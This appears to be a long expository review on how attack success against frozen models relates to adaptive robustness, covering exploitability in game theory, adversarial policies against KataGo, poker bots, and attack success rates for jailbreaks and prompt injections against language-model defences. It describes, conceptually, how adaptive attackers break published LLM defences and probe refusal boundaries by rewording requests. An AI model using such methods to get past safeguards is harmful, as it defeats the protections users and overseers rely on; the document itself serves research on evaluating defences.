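# What attack success against a frozen model says about adaptive robustness

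## Fixed models, attack success rates and exploitability

Adversarial testing means searching for inputs or moves that make an AI system fail, usually so that its makers can find the weakness before someone malicious does. The system under attack is called the victim, and the player or program attacking it is the adversary. The victim may be an image classifier, a poker program or a chatbot. In most of these tests the victim is fixed, or "frozen" as many papers put it. Its weights, the numbers a neural network acquires in training, do not change during the attack, and neither does the rule it uses to turn an input into an action. The adversary can therefore see the result of each attempt and try again against the same unchanged victim.

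Tests of this kind measure how often an attack gets a chatbot to answer forbidden requests, or how many chips a card-playing program loses per hand. The results are harder to interpret for a contest in which both sides learn, because attackers drop methods that stop working and companies patch their systems. A high success rate against a fixed model might indicate problems in every later version, or it might mostly reflect the fixed model's inability to learn from earlier attacks. A low rate might come from a strong defence or a weak attack. Many of the terms for distinguishing these cases come from game theory, which defines the weakness of a fixed strategy exactly.

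### Attacking a copy

A threat model specifies what an attacker can do. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical one for the board game Go. The victim follows a fixed policy, as a trained program does when its owner releases it and doesn't update the weights. The attacker can run a copy of the program, for example because it is open-source or on sale, and can query the copy's neural network on any position.

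An adversary with a copy of the victim can lose ten thousand practice games and use up only some computing time. Nobody on the victim's side sees those games, and the copy doesn't learn from them. If the next game turns up a winning line, the adversary can use it repeatedly against the real victim, which is the same program.

A fixed model follows the same rule throughout, but its behaviour can vary with its input. A fixed Go program plays differently in different positions, and a fixed chatbot's replies depend on the conversation so far. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, separates stateless players from stateful ones, whose choices can depend on a memory of earlier games. A fixed model, in the sense used here, carries no such memory from one attack to the next. It may act partly at random, but this helps less than one might hope. Goodfellow's *A Research Agenda*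 (2019) describes any fixed model, even a randomised one, as a "sitting duck" once an attacker has found a weak point, because the attacker can keep returning to the same mistake.

A fixed opponent also gives the adversary a simpler kind of problem. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues point out in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020) that fixing one player's policy turns a two-player game into a single-agent one. The opponent becomes part of the environment, like the dice in backgammon. The adversary can then learn to beat it through standard reinforcement learning, which improves a program by trial, error and reward. If the opponent were learning too, the adversary would be training against a changing policy.

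### Two meanings of "adaptive robustness"

As a remedy, Goodfellow proposes a model that keeps changing its decision rule while deployed. Some people would call that adaptive robustness, but the phrase also has a quite different meaning.

In one sense, a system is adaptively robust if it withstands attackers who adapt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) have this sense in mind in *The Attacker Moves Second* when they ask researchers to test defences against attackers who tailor their method to each defence and put considerable resources into doing so. The system under attack can stay fixed throughout such a test.

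In the other sense, the defender adapts. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "adaptive defense" for systems that reconfigure themselves when they meet a new attack. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) motivates this by noting that an attacker can reword a request after each refusal and learn a little more about where the refusal boundary lies, while the usual defence retains nothing from the attacks it has blocked or let through. An updating defender retains information from those attacks and changes its model, filters or rules accordingly.

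Being adaptive and being hard to exploit don't imply each other. A rock-paper-scissors player who always picks each gesture with probability one third never learns anything, yet no opponent, however adaptive, can do better than break even on average. A player who does learn can be easy to exploit if the opponent knows the learning rule, as Neller and Lanctot (2013) point out about the rule they teach in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. A claim of adaptive robustness therefore needs to specify which side adapts.

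### Best response and exploitability

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Two-player poker is zero-sum, and so are chess and Go if a loss subtracts as many points as a win adds. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the highest average payoff one player can guarantee itself against any opponent is also the lowest average payoff the other player can hold it to. This amount is called the game value. It is zero in rock-paper-scissors and in any zero-sum game where the players take turns in both seats, since an advantage for one seat is an equal disadvantage for the other.

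A best response is the strategy that does as well as possible against one given, known strategy. Exploitability measures how much a fixed strategy loses to its best response, relative to the game value. Write σ for the victim's strategy, *a* for any strategy the adversary could use, *u*(*a*, σ) for the adversary's average payoff when the two meet, and *v* for the value of the game from the adversary's seat. Then

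exploitability of σ = (largest *u*(*a*, σ) over all *a*) − *v*

*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) uses this form of exploitability. It cannot fall below zero, because the adversary can always secure at least *v*, and it equals zero when σ is an optimal strategy. Timbers and colleagues average it over the two seats, so the two game values cancel and don't need to be known. Because the conventions differ, a reader should check which one each paper uses before comparing their numbers.

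Neller and Lanctot give their students an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. Suppose the winner of each round takes one unit from the loser, and neither player gains or loses on a draw. An adversary who always plays the same gesture then fares as follows:

| Adversary always plays | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
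| Paper | 40% | 30% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

Any mixture of the three gestures earns a weighted average of the payoffs in the last column, so no mixture earns more than always playing paper. The game value is zero, and the exploitability of the 40/30/30 player is 0.1 units a round. Over 10,000 rounds against constant paper, that player's expected loss is 1,000 units, with a standard deviation of about 83 units.

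An adversary who does not know the percentages can estimate them by practising on a copy. After a thousand rounds, the adversary can estimate the share of rock to within about one and a half percentage points, which is enough to see that rock comes up too often.

The loss of 1,000 units assumes that the victim never changes its strategy. Anyone who noticed that their opponent always played paper would switch to scissors long before the ten-thousandth round. A learning player's losses need a different measure, regret, which compares them with the result of the best single choice in hindsight.

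A player can also have a respectable record and still be exploitable. The same 40/30/30 player breaks even against an opponent who mixes evenly, and wins 0.1 a round from one who always plays scissors. A tournament against only such opponents would not reveal the weakness. The player who does expose it isn't necessarily good, since constant paper loses one unit every round to constant scissors.

Programs that are maximally exploitable can still differ greatly in strength. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particular line of play with a program that always resigns. A best response beats either of them every time, so both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is a much better player. They suggest also measuring how hard the winning response is to learn, for instance by the amount of training it takes. Wang and colleagues similarly record the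 adversary's computing time along with its win rate. Otherwise, one could "attack" a program simply by using more compute to train a stronger all-round player.

### Why a working attack sets a floor and a failed one sets no ceiling

Finding the exact best response is often impossible, so researchers use whatever attack they can build. The best response is by definition at least as good as any other legal strategy, so any legal attack's average winnings, minus the game value, are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) bases its method on this argument. The argument also holds for weak attacks. For example, an adversary who plays paper 70% of the time and rock 30% wins an average of 0.07 a round against the 40/30/30 player, so that player's exploitability is at least 0.07.

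The floor applies to average winnings, which a short match can misestimate. Over 100 rounds, constant paper wins 10 units on average, but the standard deviation is about 8, so a lucky run could make the weakness look far bigger than it is. The floor also applies only to the exact victim that the adversary played, with the same weights and settings. A later version may be more or less exploitable.

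Failed attacks are much less informative than successful ones. Suppose the adversary had tried only constant rock and constant scissors. One breaks even and the other loses money, so both attacks would have failed even though the player's exploitability is 0.1.

Lisý and Bowling give a more extreme example from two-player no-limit poker, in which each side starts a hand with 200 big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The victim calls every bet, whatever its cards. An attack that may only fold or call wins nothing on average, because both sides just call to the end. The best response waits until all the cards are out and then bets everything whenever it is more likely than not to hold the better hand. It does so on half of all hands and wins three quarters of those bets, for an average profit of ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200, or 50 big blinds a hand. Restricting the attack to folding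 and calling therefore hid how exploitable the victim is.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make the same point about image classifiers, which fail on pictures with small, well-chosen changes. They define the true adversarial risk as the average loss under the worst permitted change to each picture. An actual attack finds changes that are at most that bad, so the measured risk is at most the true risk. They call the gap between the two obscurity. A model may score well because it has few damaging inputs or because the attack misses many of them. They suggest asking whether a test would detect such inputs if they existed, which is often easier to answer than whether they exist.

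Failed attacks alone can't establish an upper bound on a model's exploitability. In a small enough game, a computer can find the exact best response to a fixed model by searching every possible line of play. Timbers and colleagues put two-player limit hold'em, with about 10^14 decision points, at the edge of what is feasible; no-limit hold'em has around 10^160 and Go about 10^170. The alternative is a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists such formal verification among the promising directions for image-type attacks but notes that researchers have yet to scale it up to today's large models. For strong Go programs and language models, tests therefore provide only lower bounds on exploitability. Failed attacks are still some evidence that any weakness takes work to find, and that evidence is stronger when the attacks were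 more varied and used more resources. NIST makes a similar practical case for such testing, which can close off many routes and make attacks too expensive for some attackers.

### Attack success rate

Language models pose a more basic problem for the game-theoretic measure, because nobody has fixed the payoffs and so there is no game value to measure against. Testers mostly report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, that a stated judge counts as successful under a stated budget. The figures usually come from red-teaming, which NIST defines as a structured effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. The most common attacks are jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around restrictions on what the model will produce, and prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in material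 that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate means little until one knows what it estimates. The choice of tasks matters first, because a high success rate is weak evidence of danger if many of the prompts are not clearly harmful. In a public set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, they found a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without harming anyone. Of ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly breach OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

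A person, a second language model or a program that looks for certain phrases must judge whether each attack succeeded, and the judge's mistakes affect the attack success rate. The judge's criterion must be relevant to safety as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a judge that marks an answer as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus", which is an exact criterion but has no bearing on safety.

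The attacker's budget matters as much as either. A tester may send one handwritten prompt per task, or may send many and count the attack as successful if any of them works. Nasr and colleagues mention a well-known automated attack, GCG, that takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short string of text. They think testers should allow a large budget, because a defence that can be broken in a day on rented hardware is not secure. This is somewhat at odds with the practice in Go of counting the resources the adversary uses, but the purposes differ, since Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defence can be broken at all.

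Rock-paper-scissors shows how much a success rate can differ from exploitability. If a win counts as a success, constant paper has a success rate of 40% against the 40/30/30 player and 33% against the player who mixes evenly. These rates are close, but only the first player loses on average. If draws also count as successes, the rates rise to 70% and 67%, although nobody plays differently. Exploitability is what the best possible attack achieves beyond what perfect play would concede anyway, whereas a success rate averages the results of a particular attack over a particular list of tasks, with no baseline subtracted. The measured rate is still a lower bound on what the best attack within the budget would achieve, provided the tasks, judge and budget are held constant and the judge makes no errors.

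What an attack success rate means also depends on how the attack was developed. A static attack is prepared without regard to the defence it meets. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives the example of fixed injection templates written in advance. Nasr and colleagues criticise many evaluations for reusing old lists of prompts that worked on an earlier model when they were published. They also object to running a general-purpose search algorithm against a new defence without adjusting the algorithm. Such a search responds to the victim's answers, but it doesn't meet their definition of an adaptive attacker because it hasn't been tailored to the defence.

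How much access an attacker has is separate from whether the attacker adapts. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none beyond the ability to send queries, and gray-box covers everything in between. Papers apply these terms differently. Wang and colleagues give their adversary the outputs of the victim's network on any input, but not its weights, and call this gray-box. Nasr and colleagues would class nearly the same access as black-box with output scores. An attacker who sees only the final text of each reply can still adapt by rewording the request after every refusal, while one who has the full weights may only paste in an existing jailbreak.

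## Three views of what a successful attack on a fixed model shows

A successful attack on a fixed model proves that this model, with these settings, had a weakness that somebody could find. Researchers disagree about how much more it shows. Some think the attack exposes a flaw that will matter when the model is in use. Others think the flaw looks worse than it is because the model cannot learn from the attack. Some security specialists doubt that success rates, high or low, help much in predicting what real attackers will do.

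Much of the argument concerns KataGo, an open-source Go program that usually plays far better than any professional. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo by leading it into serious mistakes that a person would avoid. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

### The weakness is real

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was superhuman by a wide margin, while language models in 2023 were still worse than people at many tasks. It had also learned by playing against itself, so throughout training it faced an opponent that gained whenever it lost, and it should already have met most of the easy tricks. If an attack succeeds even against KataGo, they argue, many other systems are probably vulnerable too. Adam Gleave, one of the lead authors, applied this argument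 to chatbots in Scientific American. He saw little near-term prospect of solving ChatGPT jailbreaks if researchers can't solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go.

The argument depends on the test resembling real use, and in some respects it does. Wang and colleagues say that deployed models usually have fixed weights. Attackers can also often get a copy to practise on, and keeping a program private may not help much. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and co-author, learned the strategy from records of the adversary's games and used it to beat Leela Zero, a different Go program. Wang and colleagues infer that an attacker could develop an attack on an open system and then use it on a closed one.

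On this view, a good record in ordinary use is weak evidence that a model can withstand attack. People had played against KataGo and used it for analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness involving large rings of connected stones. FAR.AI's own summary of the work, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), points out that such rings rarely occur in games between people but that a simple strategy reliably produces them.

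Losing to a stronger player would not reveal a specific flaw in KataGo, so Wang and colleagues looked for a circle of results in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, and human players beat the adversary. Rock-paper-scissors has a similar circle, in which constant paper beats the 40/30/30 player on average, the 40/30/30 player beats constant scissors on average, and constant scissors beats constant paper.

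Nasr and colleagues judge defences for language models by a standard from computer security, where a defence counts as robust if the strongest human attackers, with large computing budgets, cannot reliably get past it. Evaluators also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a convention that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's writing on ciphers in 1883. This assumption is reasonable because whoever deploys a filter has to commit to a design, which attackers can study before they choose a method. For Nasr and colleagues, one successful adaptive attack is therefore enough to show that a defence isn't robust. They tested 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

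One view is that a defence deserves no partial credit for stopping known attacks. In most machine learning, a model that handles familiar cases and fails on unfamiliar ones is still useful, because most cases are familiar. But attackers look for the unfamiliar ones. A defence trained on a list of known attacks can score well on that list and fail as soon as someone tries a new one.

How much an attacker gains by moving second depends on how good the defence is. A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move at random with equal probability can announce this strategy in advance and lose nothing, whereas the 40/30/30 player would lose 0.1 a round on average, the full exploitability of that strategy. Nobody knows how to compute an optimal defence for a chatbot, so its designers should expect to lose something by committing first.

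A broken defence may also stay broken, because attackers can share a working attack and a repair may stop only the version the defender has seen. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, which stopped the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further until it was winning again. This further training took more computing power for each gain in win rate, so they think it plausible that much more defensive training for KataGo would make the computing power needed to exploit it impractical. They also allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues concede that filters have some practical value because they block unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

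### The test exaggerates the weakness

People who think the test exaggerates accept that the attacks work, but they object that it rules out the most ordinary defence against a trick, which is to notice it and stop falling for it. If the 40/30/30 player notices the constant paper after 100 rounds and starts mixing evenly, the expected loss over 10,000 rounds is 10 units instead of 1,000, although the exploitability at the start is the same.

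They also object to how much the adversary practiced. Its training took the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a single graphics processor. No person would play an opponent that many times, and anyone who did would be playing differently by the end.

A fair comparison with people is hard in the other direction, too. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat the adversary convincingly. But according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, the adversary chose its moves as if he were KataGo with almost no search. Nobody had trained an adversary against him. His win is good evidence that the adversary is a weak player, but it doesn't show whether he has a comparable weakness.

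The owners of deployed systems can also change them. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that every attack takes time to construct, so retraining a model even once a quarter limits how long an attack stays useful. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for leaving this out. It studies programs that watch network traffic for signs of a break-in, and considers attacks on them especially impractical when the model keeps changing.

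Scheduled retraining differs somewhat from what a person does after a loss, though. Somebody has to collect the data and run the training, and the copies already on users' machines don't change until the users update them.

### The exchange on LessWrong

The American Go E-Journal (2023) reported on 19 February that a human player had comprehensively beaten a top-ranked Go program. The player, Pelrine, had studied the adversary's strategy beforehand and had no computer help during the games. Readers of LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, argued about what his win showed.

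The participant who opened one discussion took the attack on KataGo as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that deep learning lacks something people have. A Go professional might have some exploitable quirk, but the participant found it hard to believe that another person could learn to exploit it so easily, and thought the professional probably wouldn't fall for it twice. KataGo would have to play many games against an adversary before it stopped losing, and then somebody could find another adversary. A second commenter thought that a person who lost this way once or twice would realise they had misunderstood something and try to work out what, while the program could go on losing in the same way. In their view, the failure to adapt was part of what was wrong with the AI, so a test ought to expose it.

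Others thought the test gave the attacker an advantage that nobody has against a person. One imagined a program that could travel back in time to replay the same game against a particular professional on a particular day, millions of times, while a strong amateur studied the results. The program might find a type of position in which the professional reliably overlooks something, but the commenter did not claim to know whether it would. Another stressed that the adversary could also practise against successively stronger versions of KataGo while "reading its mind". The commenter backed down when someone questioned that phrase, perhaps too quickly, since Wang and colleagues did let the adversary use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, though Pelrine had no such help at the board.

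The commenters also gave human examples. Stage magicians and con artists exploit regular failures of perception and judgement, and some people stay in abusive relationships despite repeated harm, so people don't always learn from their losses either. The person who started the discussion replied that people already have plenty of incentive to find tricks that work on other people, yet no magician wins at Go with a strange sequence of moves that confuses the opponent. This is a reasonable answer to the examples, but it doesn't answer the time-travel story, because nobody has been able to replay the same human opponent from the same starting point, however strong the incentive.

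Pelrine's strategy captures stones and wins under both computer scoring rules and the rules people normally use. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* describes an earlier attack on KataGo that relied on a difference between those rules. A few readers had that attack in mind when they suspected that Pelrine's whole result depended on a technicality, and others corrected them.

The two sides agreed on most of the facts, but one was concerned with how much a player loses to the best available trick on a given day, and the other with how soon the player stops losing to it. A professional could be as exploitable as KataGo on any given day and still lose far fewer games over a year. The first concern matters more for a program that thousands of people install and rarely update, and the second for a service whose operator sees the attacks and can respond.

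In another LessWrong discussion, following Taran's post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), a critic called the framing misleading because the training run that produced the winning strategy used something like 7 to 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo itself. Another participant replied that chess players prepare for matches in much the same way. Anyone about to face Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, would study his games with a computer and play any refutation it found of an opening he liked. The participant asked whether the computer would then have beaten Carlsen, and whether a friend who had found the winning line would have beaten him.

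The critic thought the comparison became strained if the challenger could query a simulated Carlsen millions of times. Another participant expected that if Carlsen still played the opening, he had an answer to the refutation and might be saving it for an important game. The defender of the comparison thought preparation was fair as long as a person had to remember it and apply it to new positions, since that is how people learn a tactic. But the defender also doubted that Carlsen had any flaw a generally weak player could exploit, and thought that exploiting a pattern in his play would probably take a leading grandmaster.

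The chess comparison is persuasive about who deserves credit for the win but less helpful about robustness. A computer that analyses Carlsen's openings studies chess positions and records of past games, but it doesn't practise against Carlsen himself. He also prepares, and by the next round he knows what beat him. The point about simplicity is a better argument against KataGo, since a strong amateur could learn its weakness from game records, but it compares a measured fact about KataGo with a guess about Carlsen.

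In the same discussion, David Wu, who created KataGo, gave a more ordinary explanation for the flaw. He estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, too few for the network to learn how to handle them. The developers had begun to start a small share of training games from such positions, and within two months the network's predictions had shifted dramatically in many of them and were still improving. Scientific American quotes Wu as saying that strong Go programs are superhuman "on average" but not "in the worst cases".

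### The rate predicts little either way

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why companies worry so little about the attacks common in the academic literature. The title refers to a standard laboratory method. An attacker with full access to a model computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would change the output, and uses it to find damaging inputs quickly. Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence of this method in a public database of AI incidents. The phishing pages that were hard for one company's detector to classify included tricks that had been known for decades.

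Apruzzese and colleagues give an economic explanation. They accept that any attack will succeed with enough resources, and they see defence as a way of increasing the resources an attacker needs. Real attackers take the route that uses the fewest resources, which may not involve the model at all. Apruzzese and colleagues also insist that attackers face whole systems, of which the model is only one component. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has four layers, and the first ones block attacks that need many attempts, so an attack that beats the neural network in a laboratory might never reach it in practice.

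Raff and colleagues give examples of easier routes. An attacker could doctor a medical scan so that a model misses a cancer, but altering the patient's record would have the same effect with much less work. Malware authors can hide their code with off-the-shelf tools and don't need machine learning. Attacks also succeed less often when attackers know less about the model. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything.

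They also work out when a company should pay for a robust model, assuming that robustness costs some accuracy. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy that the robust version gives up. They suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same and training costs nothing extra, the two models break even when

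*z* = *A* × *p*

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth choosing, a drop of no more than 0.95 percentage points. Extra training costs make it even less attractive. Raff and colleagues therefore advise most companies to keep the more accurate model and put safeguards around it, such as sign-up checks, hand-written rules and random audits. The calculation already assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, so a high success rate in the laboratory can't change the advice, but more frequent attacks could.

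The advice is much more sensitive to what a successful attack costs. If it costs *k* times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning gives

*z* = *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

The robust model can lose 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still break even when *k* = 10, and almost 48 points when *k* = 100. Raff and colleagues say that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudulent borrower moves the money to a country that won't cooperate in recovering it. Under their model, leaving a system as it is makes sense when attacks are rare and cost little, but robustness is the better choice when a single successful attack is very expensive.

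Raff and colleagues also describe a case in which robust machine learning was one of the only workable remedies. Researchers reverse-engineered the Cylance antivirus program and found strings of text that made malicious files look harmless. The company could hardly prevent the reverse engineering, because customers need the program on their computers. KataGo is in the same situation, since anyone can practise on a copy. On this point, Raff and colleagues are closer to Wang and colleagues than the titles of their papers suggest.

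The argument about gradients continues. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for network intrusion detectors, which are not designed for outsiders to query. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) counters that an attacker without gradients could make random changes, keep the best one and repeat, but it assumes this attacker rather than reporting an observed one. Apruzzese and colleagues grant that real attackers may be computing gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and they would like better forensic methods for recognising such attacks.

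None of this applies straightforwardly to chatbots. Nasr and colleagues find gradient methods unreliable against language models and say skilled people often do better by trial and error. Typing a cleverly worded request takes very little effort, so attacking the model itself may well be the easiest route.

Chouldechova and colleagues object to success rates on different grounds. They treat each measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and two such probabilities may not be comparable. They liken many comparisons of attack success rates to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. If each attempt at a task has an independent 1% chance of success, a tester who makes one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 1%, while a tester who makes 100 attempts and counts any success will report about 63%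 for the same model and attack. They don't reject such figures altogether, but they ask that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing and that the tests measure them properly.

These doubts apply to low attack success rates as much as to high ones. A company whose model resists every attack in a laboratory may still lose money to someone who defrauds it without attacking the model.

### Disagreements about fact

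Part of the dispute is about what to count as robustness, but much of it turns on questions that researchers can investigate.

A strong fixed policy need not be exploitable in principle, since an optimal strategy has zero exploitability and idealised forms of self-play converge to one. Wang and colleagues are confident that KataGo must have weak spots because nobody can compute perfect play in Go, but they say these could be very hard to find. The practical questions are how large the weaknesses are and how much effort it takes to find them.

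It is also unclear whether exploits fade as players get stronger. Wang and colleagues cite theoretical work which suggests that in games like Go, rock-paper-scissors cycles become less common at high levels of skill. KataGo was caught in such a cycle even though it could beat top professionals. But the adversary's win rate fell from 97% to 72% as KataGo's search grew from about 4,000 positions a move to ten million, though searching that many is already too slow for many uses.

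Taran asks whether repairs generalise. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with a bug or two that further training could remove, or there might be "a huge field of miscalibrations" in which every repair leaves room for a new adversary. Wu's explanation gives some support to the first possibility, but the evidence since then has been less encouraging. *Iterated adversarial training*, on the Go project's website, describes a version of KataGo that had trained against a series of adversaries and still lost 42% of its games to a new one, even when it examined 65,536 positions a move.

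Continual updating might help even if no single repair is complete, or it might achieve nothing. One LessWrong commenter imagined a Go network that cannot recognise rings in general. An adversary learns to build them in the top left corner, and the network learns to avoid trouble there. The adversary then moves to the top right, where the network learns to avoid trouble but forgets what it learned about the top left, and the two continue around the board indefinitely. But if each repair made the next attack harder to find, as happened in the first round with KataGo, attackers might give up while some weaknesses remained.

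A final question is whether a system with a 90% attack success rate in laboratory tests is harmed more in deployment than one with a 10% rate. Answering it would take records of what attackers tried, what worked and what resources they used. Apruzzese and colleagues found that real systems are mostly closed to researchers, and that the research literature seldom measures such resources in a usable form. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning that they found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

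## Poker: does worst-case exploitability predict losses to real opponents?

For some poker programs, researchers know both how much a worst-case opponent would win and how much actual opponents did win. This evidence is missing for most deployed systems. Researchers can calculate the worst-case figure exactly in one form of the game and partially in others. The figure for actual opponents comes from competitions between programs and matches against people, including professionals.

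Poker also has a finer scale than chess or Go, because a player can lose a few chips or many. Researchers measure losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). Someone who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h, because the player's forced bet alternates between one big blind and half of one. A professional hopes to win at least 50 mbb/h from a weaker opponent.

The programs discussed here play two-player Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and five public cards appear over four betting rounds. A player can fold and give up the hand, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise it. Checking means passing when there is no bet to match. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, while in no-limit hold'em a player may bet any amount up to all their chips.

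### Exact best responses in limit hold'em

Searching every line of play in limit hold'em means visiting about 9 × 10^17 states, which would take about ten years at three billion states per second. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) cut this to about a day without approximation.

The victim can't see the attacker's cards, so it acts the same way whatever they are. The conventional calculation still looks up the victim's strategy again for each hand the attacker might hold. Johanson and colleagues avoid this repetition by going through each sequence of public cards and bets only once, keeping a list of the victim's possible hands and the probability that its strategy would have brought it to that point with each one. At the end of the sequence, they compare every hand the attacker could hold with the whole list to get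 the attacker's average winnings. Then they work backwards, choosing the most profitable action for each hand. Treating equivalent suits alike reduces the work by a further factor of about 21, and 72 processors can share the rest.

They applied the method to seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, in which Rockhopper was the top-ranked program:

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
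|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, first version | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean, second version | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper finished ahead of both versions of Hyperborean, although a best response would win more than twice as much from Rockhopper as from either of them. PULPO is an even clearer case. It gives up some safety to win more from weak opponents, and it won that year's other event, which rewarded winning as much as possible from the whole field. An opponent who knew PULPO's strategy could have won 399 mbb/h from it, but none of its competitors won that much.

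Even the least exploitable program in the table would lose 135 mbb/h to its best response, more than two and a half times what a professional aims to win. Johanson and colleagues think an adversary is unlikely to win that much without knowing the program's complete strategy in advance.

Most of these programs had the same kind of weakness because their designers, unable to solve the full game, solved a smaller one that grouped similar hands together. This is called abstraction. Finer abstractions generally gave less exploitable programs, but longer training did not always help. In one experiment, exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly, even as the strategy kept improving in the simplified game. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model gets better on its training data and worse on new data.

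### A fixed strategy with almost nothing to exploit

Four years later, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had essentially solved the game without any abstraction. Their program, Cepheus, learned by playing against itself. For each possible action at each decision point, it kept a running total of regret, which measures how much better that action would have done than the program's actual strategy. It then chose among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. The algorithm, CFR+, resets any negative total to zero, so an action that has done badly for a long time can be chosen again as soon as it does well. Training took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers.

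In an extended article under the same title, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) give the exploitability of Cepheus as 0.986 mbb/h. They call the game "essentially" solved because a human lifetime would be too short to show that the strategy is imperfect. Suppose someone plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That makes about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 mbb. To be 95% sure of finishing ahead, the opponent would need an average advantage of about

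1.64 × 5,000 / √61,320,000 ≈ 1.05 mbb/h

Cepheus loses slightly less than this to its worst possible opponent, so it would have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of being ahead after 70 years of play.

Cepheus does not learn from its opponents or remember them, and its makers published its strategy on a website. An attacker can therefore practise against it as much as they like and gain almost nothing, so a fixed model isn't necessarily easy to exploit. By contrast, *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a set of poker programs and tests, includes a simple player that switches strategy at random after a certain number of hands. The paper describes this player as highly exploitable.

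Cepheus was feasible only because the game is small, though. Even with compression, its makers needed about 11 terabytes of storage, and no-limit hold'em has far too many decision points for this approach.

### Local best response, step by step

Lisý and Bowling designed an attack for no-limit hold'em called local best response. It can query the victim's program for the probability of each action with any private cards. It uses these probabilities to estimate what the victim holds, then picks the bet that looks best at that moment.

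There are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. At the start of a hand, the attack treats all pairs that don't include its own cards as equally likely. After each of the victim's actions, it applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the victim would have taken that action with those cards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. For example, if the victim always raises with two aces but raises with two fours only a fifth of the time, a raise makes any particular pair of aces five times as likely as any particular pair of fours.

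When its turn comes, the attack considers a list of possible bets. For each one, it calculates the probability *f* that the victim will fold, and updates the list of likely hands for the case where the victim stays in. It then deals out every possible combination of the remaining public cards to find the probability *w* of winning against those hands. It assumes that after this bet both players will check or call to the end. If the pot contains *P* and there is no bet to match, betting an amount *a* is worth

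*f* × *P* + (1 − *f*) × [*w* × (*P* + *a*) − (1 − *w*) × *a*]

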